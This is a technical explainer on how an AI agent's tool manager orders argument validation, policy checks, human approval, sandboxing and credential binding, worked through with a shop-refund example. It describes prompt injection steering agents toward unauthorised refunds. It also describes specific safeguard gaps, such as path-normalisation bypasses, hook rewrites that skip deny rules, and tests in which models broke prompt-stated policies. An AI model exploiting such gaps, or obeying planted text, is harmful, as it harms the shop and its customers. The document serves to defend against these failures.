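# The order of validation, policy checks, approval, sandboxing and credential binding in an agent's tool calls

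## How a tool manager differs from a plain function call

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it cannot open a file, query a database or send anyone money. An AI agent is a language model joined to software that can do these things. The software gives the model a list of tools, the model writes a request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, and the software runs the tool. This request is known as a tool call. Companies now connect agents to source code, email accounts and payment systems, so what the software does between receiving a tool call and running the tool matters a great deal.

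*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the term agent harness for the software that surrounds the model: tools, memory, sandboxes, validators, permission boundaries and the loop that keeps the agent going. The tool manager is the part of the harness that checks, authorises, executes and records each tool call. It works in steps, and some of these steps give no protection if they run in the wrong order. For example, an approval step can't stop a payment that has already gone out.

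### One agent turn

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes a five-step exchange between a model and an application. The application sends the model the user's request and a definition of each tool, written as a JSON schema (a machine-readable list of the fields a tool takes and their types). The model replies with a tool call. The application runs its own code on the arguments. It then sends the output to the model along with the earlier messages, and the model answers in text. Often the model calls another tool instead, and the cycle repeats. Wang and Sengupta (2026), in *From Translation to Superset*, report a default limit of 50 rounds for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which they translated from Rust into Python.

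The model never runs a tool itself. Ordinary application code handles the third step, and a plain dispatcher and a tool manager differ only in what they do at that step.

For example, an online shop might use a support agent. A customer who paid $120 for an order writes that it arrived broken and asks for a refund. The model looks up the order and proposes a call to `issue_refund` with the order number and an amount of 120. The shop's policy allows automatic refunds of up to $50, requires a person's approval for larger ones, and forbids refunds above $500.

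### The same call in two programs

A plain dispatcher looks up the name and calls the function:

```
function dispatch(call):
    tool = tools[call.name]
    return tool(call.arguments)
```

This code sends the $120 immediately. If the model writes 12000 because another tool gave the price in cents, the code passes 12000 along. The shop can put its refund policy in the model's instructions, but neither line of the program checks it. The function also runs with whatever payment key the surrounding process holds, which may well work for every order in the shop.

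A tool manager does more before the tool runs, and a little more afterwards:

```
function handle(call, user):
    tool = resolve(call.name)               # unknown tool: refuse
    args = validate(tool, call.arguments)   # bad field, type or range: refuse
    decision = policy(user, tool, args)     # allow, deny or ask

    if decision is deny: refuse
    if decision is ask:
        answer = seek_approval(user, tool, args)
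        if answer is no: refuse
        if answer changes args: return handle(changed call, user)

    box = prepare_sandbox(tool, args)
    key = bind_credential(user, tool, args)
    reserve(call, args)                     # durable note: about to run
    result = box.run(tool, args, key)       # dispatch
    check_result(tool, result)
    record(call, decision, result)
    return result
```

For the refund, the manager first finds `issue_refund` in its list of tools. Argument validation confirms that the call has the right fields, with values of the right types and in the right ranges. It also puts the call into canonical form, the single normalised version that every later step uses, with the amount in one agreed unit. The policy check, which runs outside the model, applies the shop's rules and returns "ask" for the $120 refund. A member of staff sees the order and the amount and approves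 this one call.

The manager then prepares a sandbox, which limits the files, network addresses and processes the tool can reach. Next, it attaches a payment key that works for this refund and soon expires, a step called credential binding. It writes a dispatch reservation, a durable record that the call is about to run, and only then hands the call to the tool. No money can move before this hand-over, which is called the dispatch. Afterwards, the manager checks the result and records what happened.

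In the pseudocode, `refuse` records the refusal and sends the model an error message. It also runs when a check crashes, times out or lacks information, which engineers call failing closed.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) gives pseudocode for its authors' own runtime, which comes close to this. For every call in a model's response, the runtime normalises the call, rejects it if it is invalid, decides between allowing, prompting and denying, logs the decision, and requests confirmation if the decision was to prompt. It then executes the remaining calls, logs the outcomes, cleans up the results for the model and updates its stored state. The pseudocode has no credential step and no separate reservation before dispatch.

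The pseudocode also decides whether to allow every call in a response before running any of them. Suppose the shop limits total refunds to $50 per order, and the model proposes two $40 refunds for the same order in one response. Both decisions would use the same stored total, zero, so both refunds would pass, for a total of $80. The check-to-use gap is the time between checking a fact and acting on it, during which the fact can change. Security texts call the resulting flaw TOCTOU, for "time of check to time of use".

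### Why the model's output is only a proposal

Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, want software to treat a model's outputs as "proposals rather than commands". A model can be wrong, and it can also be influenced by text it reads while working, such as a web page or an order note containing planted instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. Sharma and Shah compare such text to user-supplied data in conventional systems, which programmers have long known to distrust. They propose constraining what can follow from the model's reasoning rather than trying to make the reasoning more reliable.

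A simpler alternative is to put the rules in the prompt and rely on the model to follow them. Microsoft tested this with 45 adversarial and 15 legitimate prompts, and reported the results in an April 2026 post introducing its Agent Governance Toolkit. The policy violation rate was 26.67 percent, which Microsoft describes as more than one in four adversarial scenarios. The test was small and internal, Microsoft had an enforcement layer to promote, and the rate surely varies with the model. Even at a much lower rate, though, the model would sometimes break the shop's $500 limit, which a few lines of ordinary code can enforce every time they run.

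The principle for where to put those lines, complete mediation, dates from the 1970s. It requires a system to check every access to every object for authority, during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. The system also needs a dependable way to identify who made each request. The principle calls for suspicion of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. For an agent, this covers retries, resumed runs, and calls from a second agent that is doing part of the first agent's work.

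Microsoft points out that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, has no built-in step where software checks a call against policy before it runs. A developer has to add a check that decides whether this agent may call this tool with these arguments at this time.

Developers can fall short of complete mediation without noticing. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, offers automatic checks called guardrails. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* says that input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. If an agent in the middle issues the refund, neither kind runs on it. OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that creates the side effect. Sharma and Shah go further and want operating-system and network controls to force every tool call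 through the manager, since a tool with another route to the payment service can escape the checks.

A tool manager can also reuse a user's earlier approval. Wang and Sengupta describe a cache in Codex CLI that keeps an approval for the rest of the turn, so the user isn't prompted repeatedly for "semantically equivalent" operations. This is a sensible convenience for a test command, but for refunds, its safety would depend on whether refunding $120 on one order counts as equivalent to refunding $120 on another.

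Even checking every access isn't enough. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an accident some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had special permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user asked the compiler for debugging output and named the billing file as the destination. The operating system checked the request, found that the compiler had permission to write there, and let it overwrite the billing data.

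So the compiler passed the check. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who had started it, with no way to indicate which one a request relied on. A privileged program that someone misleads into misusing its authority is now called a confused deputy.

A tool manager is in much the same position as that compiler. It holds the shop's payment key and acts for whichever customer is writing. Suppose one customer's message leads the model to propose a refund on another customer's order. The payment service receives a valid key and pays, because it checks whether the shop may refund the order, not whether this customer may request the refund. This is why both `policy` and `bind_credential` in the pseudocode above take `user` as an input. Jin and colleagues list the same failure among the threats to their runtime and pair it with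 context-aware authorisation.

Tymshare first tried a patch that let a program switch explicitly between two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it. Credential binding partly adopts this idea by supplying the authority to pay with one particular call, whereas a plain dispatcher keeps that authority in the process, where any call can use it.

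A rule enforced outside the model can still depend on values the model supplies. Jin and colleagues illustrate their permission system with a support desk where a tool sends replies to customers. Their example policy allows the reply if the call's `confidence` argument, which the model supplies, is at least 0.9, and denies it otherwise. The decision is deterministic, but a model misled by planted text can presumably still report a confidence of 0.95. The refund tool would have the same weakness if the manager took the order's price from the call instead of looking it up.

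### Where the order comes from

Many of the steps can't run earlier because they need information that isn't available yet. Validation needs the tool's definition, which the manager finds by resolving the name. The comparison with $50 needs an amount that is a number in a known unit. A reviewer needs the finished call, and a key for one order needs the order number.

Authority needs a separate argument, because nothing technical stops a program from fetching the payment key before consulting the policy. But a bug, or other code in the same process, could then use the key before the policy check denies the request. Checking the policy first matters even more for side effects, since a refund that has reached the customer's bank is hard to take back. The first invariant of Sharma and Shah's design is that no action with side effects runs without a deterministic policy decision to allow it.

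The remaining reason is to save reviewers' time. People are slow, and each request takes some of their attention, so it makes sense for software to reject malformed and forbidden calls before anyone sees them. A reviewer who spends five minutes on a $700 refund has wasted that time if the policy forbids the payment. In the Python version of Codex CLI, as Wang and Sengupta describe it, one function works from the fastest check to the slowest: it compares a call with configured patterns, then has a language model assess the risk, and prompts the user last. This reason is weaker than the others, because a shop that asked its staff before running the policy check would annoy them but still block every forbidden refund.

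Put together, these reasons give a partial order, which fixes the sequence of some pairs of steps and leaves other pairs free:

```
resolve → validate → policy → approval (if required)
        → credential → reserve → dispatch → check result
sandbox → dispatch
any change to the arguments → back to validate
every decision and outcome → record
```

The timing of sandbox creation is the most flexible. The sandbox must exist before dispatch, and if its limits depend on the arguments (such as which directory a command may write to), it must also wait for validation. Within those constraints, the manager can start it while the reviewer is still reading, or keep one ready in advance. At worst, the sandbox goes unused. Recording happens throughout. Jin and colleagues require the trace to contain, for each executed call, a decision event *e*<sub>d</sub>, a start event *e*<sub>s</sub> and a terminal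 event *e*<sub>t</sub>, in that order. A denied call has a decision event and a cancelled outcome.

The loop that sends a changed call back through validation and then policy is easy to leave out. Suppose the reviewer means to give the customer $100 but types 1000 by mistake. The shop's policy forbids that amount, but the policy check ran on $120. Without the loop, the tool pays out $1000, an amount that was never checked. The same problem arises when a hook, which is developer code that the manager runs at a fixed point, rewrites an argument before the call reaches the tool.

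### Three published sequences

Three published accounts set out steps of this kind in order. Sharma and Shah propose an architecture, and Wang and Sengupta describe a coding agent in production. OpenAI's guide to guardrails and review recommends five steps to developers whose agents carry out authorised security testing, where a written agreement sets out which machines the agent may access.

| Step | Sharma and Shah | Wang and Sengupta, on Codex CLI | OpenAI's five steps |
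|---|---|---|---|
| Argument validation | First, with normalisation | Not a stage | Not a step |
| Policy check | Second, followed by risk and budget checks | First | Steps 1 to 3: compare the call with the agreed scope, give it to a separate policy component or reviewer, deny what is out of bounds |
| Approval | Outside the pipeline | Second, by an automated reviewer or the user | Step 4, for ambiguous or high-risk actions |
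| Sandbox | At execution | Third, at execution | Step 5, as file, network, identity and project boundaries |
| Credential binding | Absent | Absent | Absent, though step 1 checks the calling identity |
| Record before dispatch | Absent | Absent | No position given |
| Result check | After execution | Result capture only | Absent |
| Final record | Last | Not a stage | Step 5 |

All three make a rule-based decision before execution. Where approval appears, it comes after the first automatic check and before the tool runs. None of the three validates the arguments again when someone changes them. In the approval procedure OpenAI describes for its SDK, the application approves or rejects a pending call, and the run then resumes.

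Some of the gaps are only in the descriptions. *Codex Source Dive (IV)*, by the blogger luna-shi, finds a router in the Codex source code that turns the model's output into a uniform internal call before permissions are applied, a form of normalisation that the three-stage summary omits. OpenAI's guide has no validation step, but its sample tool for cancelling an order declares that the order number must be a number. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can also log tool decisions and results, but it doesn't export those logs unless the user enables it.

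Codex does not strictly follow the order "policy, approval, sandbox". According to OpenAI's sandboxing documentation, the user sets the boundaries beforehand, and a command that stays inside them runs without confirmation. Codex asks for approval when a task needs to go beyond them, so the sandbox helps determine whether anyone has to approve at all. This fits the partial order, which does not specify which of the two steps comes first, and it suits coding, where most commands affect only a working directory. A refund always has effects outside the sandbox, so the shop benefits much less from this arrangement.

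Sharma and Shah put human approval in their policy layer, where a permission can require it and a policy decision can be to allow, deny or defer. Presumably the $120 refund would be deferred and wait for the scheduler. Their pipeline writes the audit log last, after execution, yet they also want the system to refuse side effects when the log is unavailable. If the manager first tries to write to the log after issuing the refund, it detects the failure too late, so the design needs at least to check that the log is available before dispatch.

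None of the three tested whether a different order does more harm, so their agreement shows only what designers consider sensible. Sharma and Shah propose evaluation criteria but report no measurements. Wang and Sengupta measured how many programming tasks each version of the agent solved (on one benchmark, 59 of 80 for the Python version and 56 for the original), but this doesn't measure the effect of the order of checks.

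None of the three sequences specifies when a tool receives its key, and this is their biggest gap. OpenAI's hosted version of Codex avoids the question by making secrets available only during setup and removing them before the agent starts work. This works well for an agent that edits code and runs tests, but a refund tool needs a key to pay anyone, so the shop has to decide when the tool receives it.

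## Checking the arguments before applying policy

The pseudocode above gives `resolve` and `validate` one line each, but a real tool manager takes about five steps to do this work. It finds the tool, parses the arguments, checks their fields and types, puts the call into canonical form, and checks that the values make sense. Each step uses the result of the one before it, and most of the policy check depends on all of them.

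### From a name to a canonical call

Once the manager has found the tool in its list, it should pin one version of the definition until dispatch, because the tool's owner might publish a new one while the call waits for approval. Suppose version 1 of `issue_refund` takes cents and version 2 takes dollars. If the manager validates 12000 as $120 under version 1 and then runs version 2, the customer receives $12,000.

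Parsing turns the argument text into data. The manager should do this once and pass the result to every later step, because two working parsers can read the same text differently. For example, JSON text can contain the same field twice, and some parsers keep the first value while others keep the last. If the policy engine reads an amount of 40 and the refund tool reads 400, the customer gets ten times what the policy allowed.

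The next checks cover fields and types. *Gecko* (2026), which presents a simulated environment for improving tool calls, describes a validator that works in a fixed order. It first confirms that all required fields are present and that there are no undefined fields. It then checks the type of each value, then the schema's limits, such as minimum and maximum values, lists of accepted values and string lengths. An optional last step uses a language model to check the call against the schema's written descriptions.

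Arguments should be converted to canonical form before their range is checked, because a range means little without a unit. Text needs normalising too. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes IntentFlow, a program that compares each argument with what the user asked for. Before comparing, it decodes web addresses and file paths and deals with look-alike letters and invisible characters. An early version compared a list of recipients as one long string, which let a call pass with an extra address on the end. Ameur and colleagues found the bug in an audit of their logs and fixed it.

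A normaliser shouldn't guess what an ambiguous value means. "1,200" is 1200 in US notation but 1.2 in German notation, so it's better to reject it and ask the model for a plain number.

Some mistakes get through all of this. If another tool gave the price of a $4.50 mug in cents, the model may propose a refund of 450, which is a valid dollar amount and below the shop's ceiling. To catch the mistake, the manager has to look up the order and see that the customer paid less than $450. *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs*, part of AWS's security guidance for agents, assigns such checks to validation: relationships between fields, facts held in other systems, and values the model can't know.

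A tool call can pass all of these checks and still request a payment the shop doesn't want to make. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks tool calls against formally verified rules, separates whether a call is well-formed from whether it is permitted. Permission can depend on earlier events, the state of the order and what the customer agreed to. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) applies the distinction to payments in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, noting that a schema can reject a malformed account number but can't detect whether a correctly formed one belongs to an attacker.

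A rough test for telling validation from policy is whether the check would give the same answer for every user and every shop. The word "ten" isn't a number for anyone, while the $500 ceiling is this shop's choice. Software doesn't always separate the two kinds of check. ai-tool-guard's *Argument Validation* describes "argument guards" that run before the library's policy engine and include both number formats and lists of databases the agent may query. Combining them can block the same calls, but anyone who wants to know what the agent may do has to look in two places. AWS recommends a separate layer for business rules, so that a company can audit them independently and change them without redeploying its tools.

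### What goes wrong when policy reads raw arguments

Suppose the model proposes a refund of "1200", as text, and the policy compares it with a ceiling that is also text:

```
"1200" <= "500"     true     # text: "1" sorts before "5"
 1200  <=  500      false    # numbers
```

The refund passes, and it also passes a text comparison with "50", so the manager would pay $1,200 automatically without any staff seeing it. Once the manager parses the amount as a number, the policy rejects it.

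The mistake happens only when both the amount and the limit are text. The limit can be text if the program loads it from a configuration file. If the limit is a number, JavaScript converts the amount to a number before comparing, and Python raises an error, which a manager that fails closed treats as a refusal. Models sometimes write numbers as text. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on extracting data from a receipt, and two of them wrote prices as text, such as "4.98" or "$4.98".

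Checking the type isn't always enough. Computers represent the result of an undefined calculation with a special value called NaN, for "not a number", which confusingly belongs to the numeric types. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN comes out false. An early prototype of ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's policy checker for tool calls, let NaN through for this reason. The two lines below show the difference between a naive comparison and the kind that replaced it:

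```
if amount > 500: refuse                                # NaN gets through
if not (finite(amount) and 0 <= amount <= 500): refuse # NaN is refused
```

The second line accepts an amount only if it is shown to be acceptable, so unexpected values are rejected by default. Strict JSON cannot represent NaN, but Python's standard JSON parser accepts it unless the developer configures it not to.

Missing values cause similar trouble. Suppose a rule allows a refund when the order isn't on a fraud list. If the call has no order number, a search of the list finds nothing, and the rule allows the refund. Most of the built-in guards in ai-tool-guard assume a missing field is optional and let it pass, which works only if an earlier check has confirmed that the required fields are present. LeanGuard's policy language treats missing or malformed data as an error rather than as "false", and LeanGuard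 admits a call only if every relevant part of the rule evaluates without an error.

A policy check can miss a forbidden file path if the path is normalised only after the check. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can block reads of the desktop folder with a rule that names `~/Desktop`, where `~` stands for the home directory. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.162 to v2.1.165 Major Updates* (2026) reports that before version 2.1.163, such a rule missed shell commands that referred to the home directory as `$HOME`. The shell replaced `$HOME` with the real path when it ran the command, after the policy check.

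Claude Code makes every path for its file tools absolute before any hook runs, which Anthropic says is meant to stop a different spelling of the same path from getting past a hook. Windows paths still contain backslashes, so a hook that looks for `/src/` never finds it, and the call proceeds. Anthropic tells developers to convert the separators themselves. A manager that converted them automatically would remove a step that developers could forget.

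Shell commands are harder to normalise because they are small programs, and sometimes the manager can't parse one at all. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026) lists a fix that makes Claude Code always ask for approval when a command ends in a dangling `&&` or `||`. Asking a person seems reasonable when software can't parse a command, at least if someone is there to answer.

### What constrained output leaves unchecked

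Constrained decoding can prevent a model from producing a malformed call, so much of this checking seems unnecessary when it is used. A language model usually writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and constrained decoding rules out every token that would break the schema. For example, the model can't put quotation marks around a value that has to be a number.

Constraining outputs works well for the errors that the schema covers. Chavan ran the five models on 14 tasks. Without constraints, 78.6 to 100 percent of outputs fit the schema, depending on the model. With constraints, all of them did, and the quoted prices became correct numbers. But one task called for a web search and an email, and the smallest model proposed only the search, with or without constraints, because the schema allowed only one call. Another model proposed both, but its email body read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

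Even when every tool call fits its schema, many can be wrong. *DConstrain* (2026) tests diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once, on 2,495 function-calling tasks. Without constraints, DiffusionGemma's output fitted the schema 89.5 percent of the time and was correct 76.4 percent of the time. When constraints enforced both the schema and a fixed field order, every output was valid but only 37.3 percent were correct. Leaving the order free raised accuracy to 81.6 percent, so nearly one valid call in five was still wrong.

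*The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that constraining a model's output does harm when it turns visible format failures into "valid wrong decisions". A tool manager would stop a malformed refund, but it would pass a well-formed refund for the wrong order on to the policy check. If anything, constrained output therefore makes the later checks more important.

Constrained output also guarantees only what the schema specifies. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) gives the example of a Google Calendar API parameter that sets the number of results per page. The parameter's written description gives a maximum of 250, but its schema doesn't, so constrained output can't enforce the limit. Decoding engines also don't support every schema. *DConstrain* reports that two established engines declare support for 69 and 60 percent of the schemas in one difficult collection. AWS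 recommends constrained output as a first layer and still checks the full schema before the tool runs. This second check also covers calls that a hook or a person changed after the model generated them.

### Calls that change after validation

The reviewer who types 1000 instead of 100 is only one source of changed arguments. Hooks and repair programs change them too.

In the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a hook that runs as soon as the model has written a call can return new input, which replaces the old input completely. In one example, a hook puts `/sandbox` in front of every path the agent writes to. If the new input fails schema validation, the model receives an error. Otherwise, the input goes through the permission rules. Anthropic lists the order: hooks, rules that deny, rules that ask for confirmation, the permission mode, rules that allow, and finally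 the application's own callback function. A hook that answers "allow" doesn't skip the rules that deny or ask.

This is a sensible arrangement, because most of the policy runs after the hooks and so applies to the changed call. Another kind of hook runs later, when Claude Code is about to ask the user for permission. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), Claude Code didn't recheck input rewritten by such a hook against the deny rules until a fix in version 2.1.110, in April 2026. This is an example of the missing loop described in the previous section.

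Hooks have other weaknesses as validators. All the hooks that match a call run in parallel and finish in no fixed order, so a hook that inspects a file path may not see a change another hook makes to it. If a hook crashes, the call still goes on to the permission rules unless the developer has set the hook to block on failure. A check that must see the final values, or must still apply when something fails, fits better in the permission rules, which run after the hooks.

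Sending a changed call back to the start requires a rule for when to stop. If the `/sandbox` hook ran on its own output, it would produce `/sandbox/sandbox`, then add another `/sandbox` on each pass. Claude Code has such a rule in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions before they run. That model has reviewed the input Claude wrote, not the input the hook returned, so Claude Code can deny the changed call. Claude can then propose the changed version itself. The hook runs again and can still deny the call or send it to the user. But, as Anthropic explains, Claude Code discards any further rewriting, so the input that runs is the one the second model reviewed.

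A changed call still has to be checked, even with a mathematical proof that the policy allows it. LeanGuard includes a program that repairs denied calls. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the model proposes to spend 70 more, the program can change the 70 to 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount, and prove that the policy allows the new call. Sankar and colleagues still require the repaired call to pass the ordinary check, because the proof holds only for the situation in which the program found the repair, and another purchase may have used up the budget since then. They have tested the repairs only on recorded denials, where the program fixed 88 of the 252 caused by argument values.

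A rewrite can also fail to take effect. A member of the team behind Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, confirmed such a bug in the forum thread *preToolUse hook updated_input silently discarded for Write tool (file creation/edit)*. When a hook changed the text of a file before the agent wrote it, Cursor dropped the change and wrote the original, so a password the hook had removed would still reach the disk. IntentFlow should catch mismatches of this kind. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the validated call in canonical form, computes it again just before the tool runs, and refuses the call if the two differ.

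The tool must also receive the canonical call. In *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a monitor rejects unknown tools and fields outside the schema, applies policy, and forwards only the arguments it has checked. Agent Tool's *Tool Execution Pipeline*, a draft standard for agent tools, specifies a normalised copy for hooks, permission prompts and transcripts, but not whether the tool receives that copy or the model's original. If the tool receives the original, a person could approve one path while the tool opens another.

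### Checking the name before the values

There is a good case for running part of the policy before parsing. Suppose the support agent proposes a call to `delete_customer`, a tool it is not allowed to use, with a megabyte of nested arguments. The manager can refuse the call based on the tool's name alone. This check takes very little compute and keeps the arguments, which planted text may have influenced, away from the parser.

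Parsing arguments calls for caution. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, has a policy core with machine-checked proofs, but it still relies on the code that passes JSON to that core, and a bug there could undo the benefit of the proofs. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), a firewall for tool calls, reads arguments nested up to 32 levels deep and at most 10,000 strings, and marks a call as suspicious if it has to cut anything off. A manager needs such limits for the tools an agent may use, but it can skip parsing for all other tools.

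Checking the tool's name can also stop many calls. In Sankar and colleagues' tests on customer-service tasks, nearly all of the 551 calls that LeanGuard stopped as invalid came from agents trying to use tools on the customer's own device. A manager could refuse those calls without reading any arguments. The name is also usually easy to extract. OpenAI's format, for instance, puts the name in its own field and the arguments in a separate JSON string.

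But the name can't distinguish a $120 refund from a $1,200 one. The way out is to split the policy into a check on the name and a check on the values:

```
tool = resolve(call.name)               # one pinned version
if not may_use(user, tool): refuse      # name check
args = parse(call.arguments)            # with size and depth limits
check_fields_and_types(tool, args)
args = canonical(tool, args)
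check_ranges(tool, args)
decision = policy(user, tool, args)     # value check
```

The name check comes after `resolve` because a tool can have aliases, and a rule against one name should cover the others. Different tools can also do the same thing. Anthropic warns that a hook protecting a file from Claude's writing and editing tools doesn't run when Claude changes the file with a shell command. *AIRGuard* (2026) addresses this by translating each call into a standard action, with a capability from a fixed list, a target and an expected effect, so one rule covers equivalent tools. The capability may be clear from the tool's name, but the target usually can't be determined without the arguments.

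The name check should be able to refuse a call but never to approve one. If a developer using the Claude Agent SDK puts a bare tool name on the list of allowed tools, Claude Code approves nearly all calls to that tool before they reach the application's callback. Anthropic warns that permission checks in the callback are then "silently bypassed". If the shop put `issue_refund` on this list and its $500 ceiling in the callback, Claude Code would approve nearly all refunds without checking the ceiling.

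### Error messages and retries

A call that fails validation hasn't done anything yet, so it's usually safe to let the model try again, but the model has to know what went wrong. Agent Tool says failures should come back to the model as tool results instead of disappearing as exceptions. A useful message names the field, the problem and the expected form, such as "amount must be a number of dollars, without quotation marks". It also helps to report every problem at once, as ai-tool-guard does, because a manager that stops at the first error may need three rounds to get three fields corrected.

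Sankar and colleagues compared a bare denial with one that included the broken rule and a hint. With the more detailed denial, agents repeated fewer blocked calls and recovered 48 actions instead of 34. Task success rose for four of the five models but fell for the largest, from 75.9 to 71.2 percent. Some of these differences may be noise, because each model tried each task only once per condition. Many of the denials also concerned permission rather than format, and format errors are probably easier to fix because the answer is usually in the schema.

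An error message can quote the schema freely because the model already has it, but other details need more care. AWS advises returning the category of the failure without stack traces or information about internal systems. When a hook in the Claude Agent SDK crashes and blocks a call, Claude receives notice of the failure but not the error text, whereas a hook that denies a call on purpose can give Claude a reason. In the refund example, "no such order for this customer" is as useful to an honest user as "order 5512 belongs to another customer", but doesn't confirm that the order exists.

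Reasons for a denial might also help an attacker. Mellafe Zuvic tested this by passing ScopeGate's reasons back to an attacking model for 40 rounds, and none of the model's 29 unauthorised attempts succeeded. The test covered only one attacker and a policy that compares values with fixed lists and limits, where knowing the reason doesn't change which values are acceptable. Reasons from a checker that looks for suspicious wording would presumably reveal more to an attacker.

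Retries need a limit, because a model can otherwise send the same broken call until it runs out of time or money. In Claude Code, for example, if a hook blocks a subagent (a second agent working for the first) from delivering its report, the subagent is told to retry up to three times, and then it ends without delivering the report that way. The shop could do the same with refunds and pass the customer to a member of staff after the third failure. It should count failures per task and tool, because a model may change one character each time and so never repeat a call exactly. AWS also recommends an alarm on the overall rate of validation failures, since a sudden rise may mean an attack on the agent or a misconfigured parameter.

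## Applying policy before anything runs

Once a tool call is in canonical form, the tool manager can check whether the shop permits it. This policy check takes five inputs and returns one of three answers:

```
decision = policy(user, tool, args, state, history)     # allow, deny or ask
```

The user, tool and arguments are familiar from the earlier pseudocode. The state consists of facts in the company's own systems, such as who placed an order and how much they paid. The history is the manager's record of what the agent has already done. The tool's name selects a set of rules, and the shop's rules for `issue_refund` fit in a few lines:

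```
function refund_policy(user, args, state, history):
    on any error: return deny
    order = state.find_order(args.order)
    total = history.refunded(order) + args.amount
    if order.customer is not user:              return deny
    if args.amount <= 0 or total > order.paid:  return deny
    if total <= 50:                             return allow
    if total <= 500:                            return ask
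    return deny
```

If the customer has had no earlier refund on this order, the total for the $120 refund is 120, and the function returns "ask". The rules use the total because the agent could otherwise issue three refunds of $40, each small enough to need no approval. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes this weakness in the Open Agent Passport, which checks each tool call against a signed list of an agent's permissions. It checks every call separately, so a series of small transfers can exceed a limit even when each transfer is within it. A planned version will keep running totals. Such a total should also include refunds that have started but not finished, as LeanGuard's records do.

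### Facts the model can't change

The model supplies only the tool's name and the arguments. The user's identity comes from the login, the order from the shop's database, the history from the manager's own records, and the limits from a configuration file. Planted text can lead the model to name another customer's order, but the policy check looks up that order and finds that it doesn't belong to the logged-in user. Mellafe Zuvic notes that letting the model determine its own permissions would be circular, since the text that corrupted the call could corrupt the permissions too.

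LeanGuard applies the same principle to claims about what has already happened. One of its rules requires the customer to confirm an exchange, and LeanGuard only accepts a confirmation recorded by trusted software outside the model. A confirmation planted in a tool's output would not satisfy the rule.

Researchers disagree about whether a model may help write the rules. Mellafe Zuvic excludes model output at every stage, including writing the policy. Sankar and colleagues had a language model draft LeanGuard's rules and then corrected them by hand. This seems reasonable to me in principle, because an attacker who plants text in an order can't influence a rule that someone approved weeks earlier. I think it depends on careful review, though, because the reviewer can miss a mistake, and Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs don't catch a rule that misstates the written policy.

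A trial run can catch some of these mistakes. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends first running new rules in a mode that only logs their decisions on live traffic, then enforcing them once the log looks right. The new rules block nothing during the trial, so the shop should keep its old checks until enforcement begins.

Mellafe Zuvic also wants the policy to stay fixed throughout a conversation. This stops a model from loosening it, but it could prevent the shop's staff from changing it when they need to. If they suspend refunds because of a wave of fraud, the suspension should apply even to conversations already under way.

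The first line of `refund_policy` denies the call if anything goes wrong. If the order database times out, for example, the policy can't check who placed the order. Returning "allow" would let refunds through unchecked during every outage. Returning "ask" would send the call to a reviewer who probably couldn't see the order either.

Policy evaluation errors are common enough to matter. In Uchibeke's public contest, people tried to talk a banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. The policy engine denied 2,419 calls, including 173 that were too malformed or incomplete to evaluate. An engine that allowed calls on error would have let all 173 past the check.

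Failing closed means that no customer gets a refund while the policy service is down. For refunds, this is usually better than failing open, since the shop can pay a customer late more easily than it can recover money. The check takes little time. Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds per decision, not counting the network trip.

### Limiting tools without checking values

Popular agent frameworks leave this check to the developer. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of three general libraries for building agents (LangChain, its companion LangGraph, and LlamaIndex) and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment service. Mellafe Zuvic searched each for a check that runs by default after the model proposes a call, examines the argument values, and denies the call on error.

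LangChain, LangGraph and LlamaIndex all limit which tools an agent can use, but by default none of them checks a tool call against a policy before running it. In LangChain and LangGraph, the dispatcher finds the tool by name, usually validates the shape of the arguments, and runs the tool. Developers can attach callbacks that observe the call, but a callback's return value can't block it. LlamaIndex confirms that the tool exists and passes it the model's arguments.

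Stripe's toolkit lets a developer choose which actions the agent may take, and a restricted key can narrow them further. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards the amount, currency and customer that the model supplies. If a shop lets its support agent issue refunds, the agent could therefore refund the wrong customer unless the shop adds its own check.

The audit covers the defaults in particular versions of public code. Developers can add the missing check, and LangChain offers a component for human approval. Stripe's hosted server may do more than its public code shows. Mellafe Zuvic therefore reports the gap as a design choice that needs hardening, not as a specific vulnerability. But a developer who sees the framework reject malformed arguments could easily assume that it also rejects unauthorised ones.

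ScopeGate fills the gap with five checks, in this order:

| Check | A call passes if |
|---|---|
| Scope | The policy lists the tool |
| Authorisation | Every restricted argument, such as an account or customer, has a value on its approved list |
| Money | The amount is a finite number between zero and a ceiling, which rules out NaN |
| Idempotency | Trusted software has supplied an idempotency key, if the tool needs one |
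| Default deny | It has passed every other check without an error |

An idempotency key lets the payment service recognise a retry and pay only once. ScopeGate returns only "allow" or "deny", so the shop would need another rule to send the $120 refund to a member of staff for approval.

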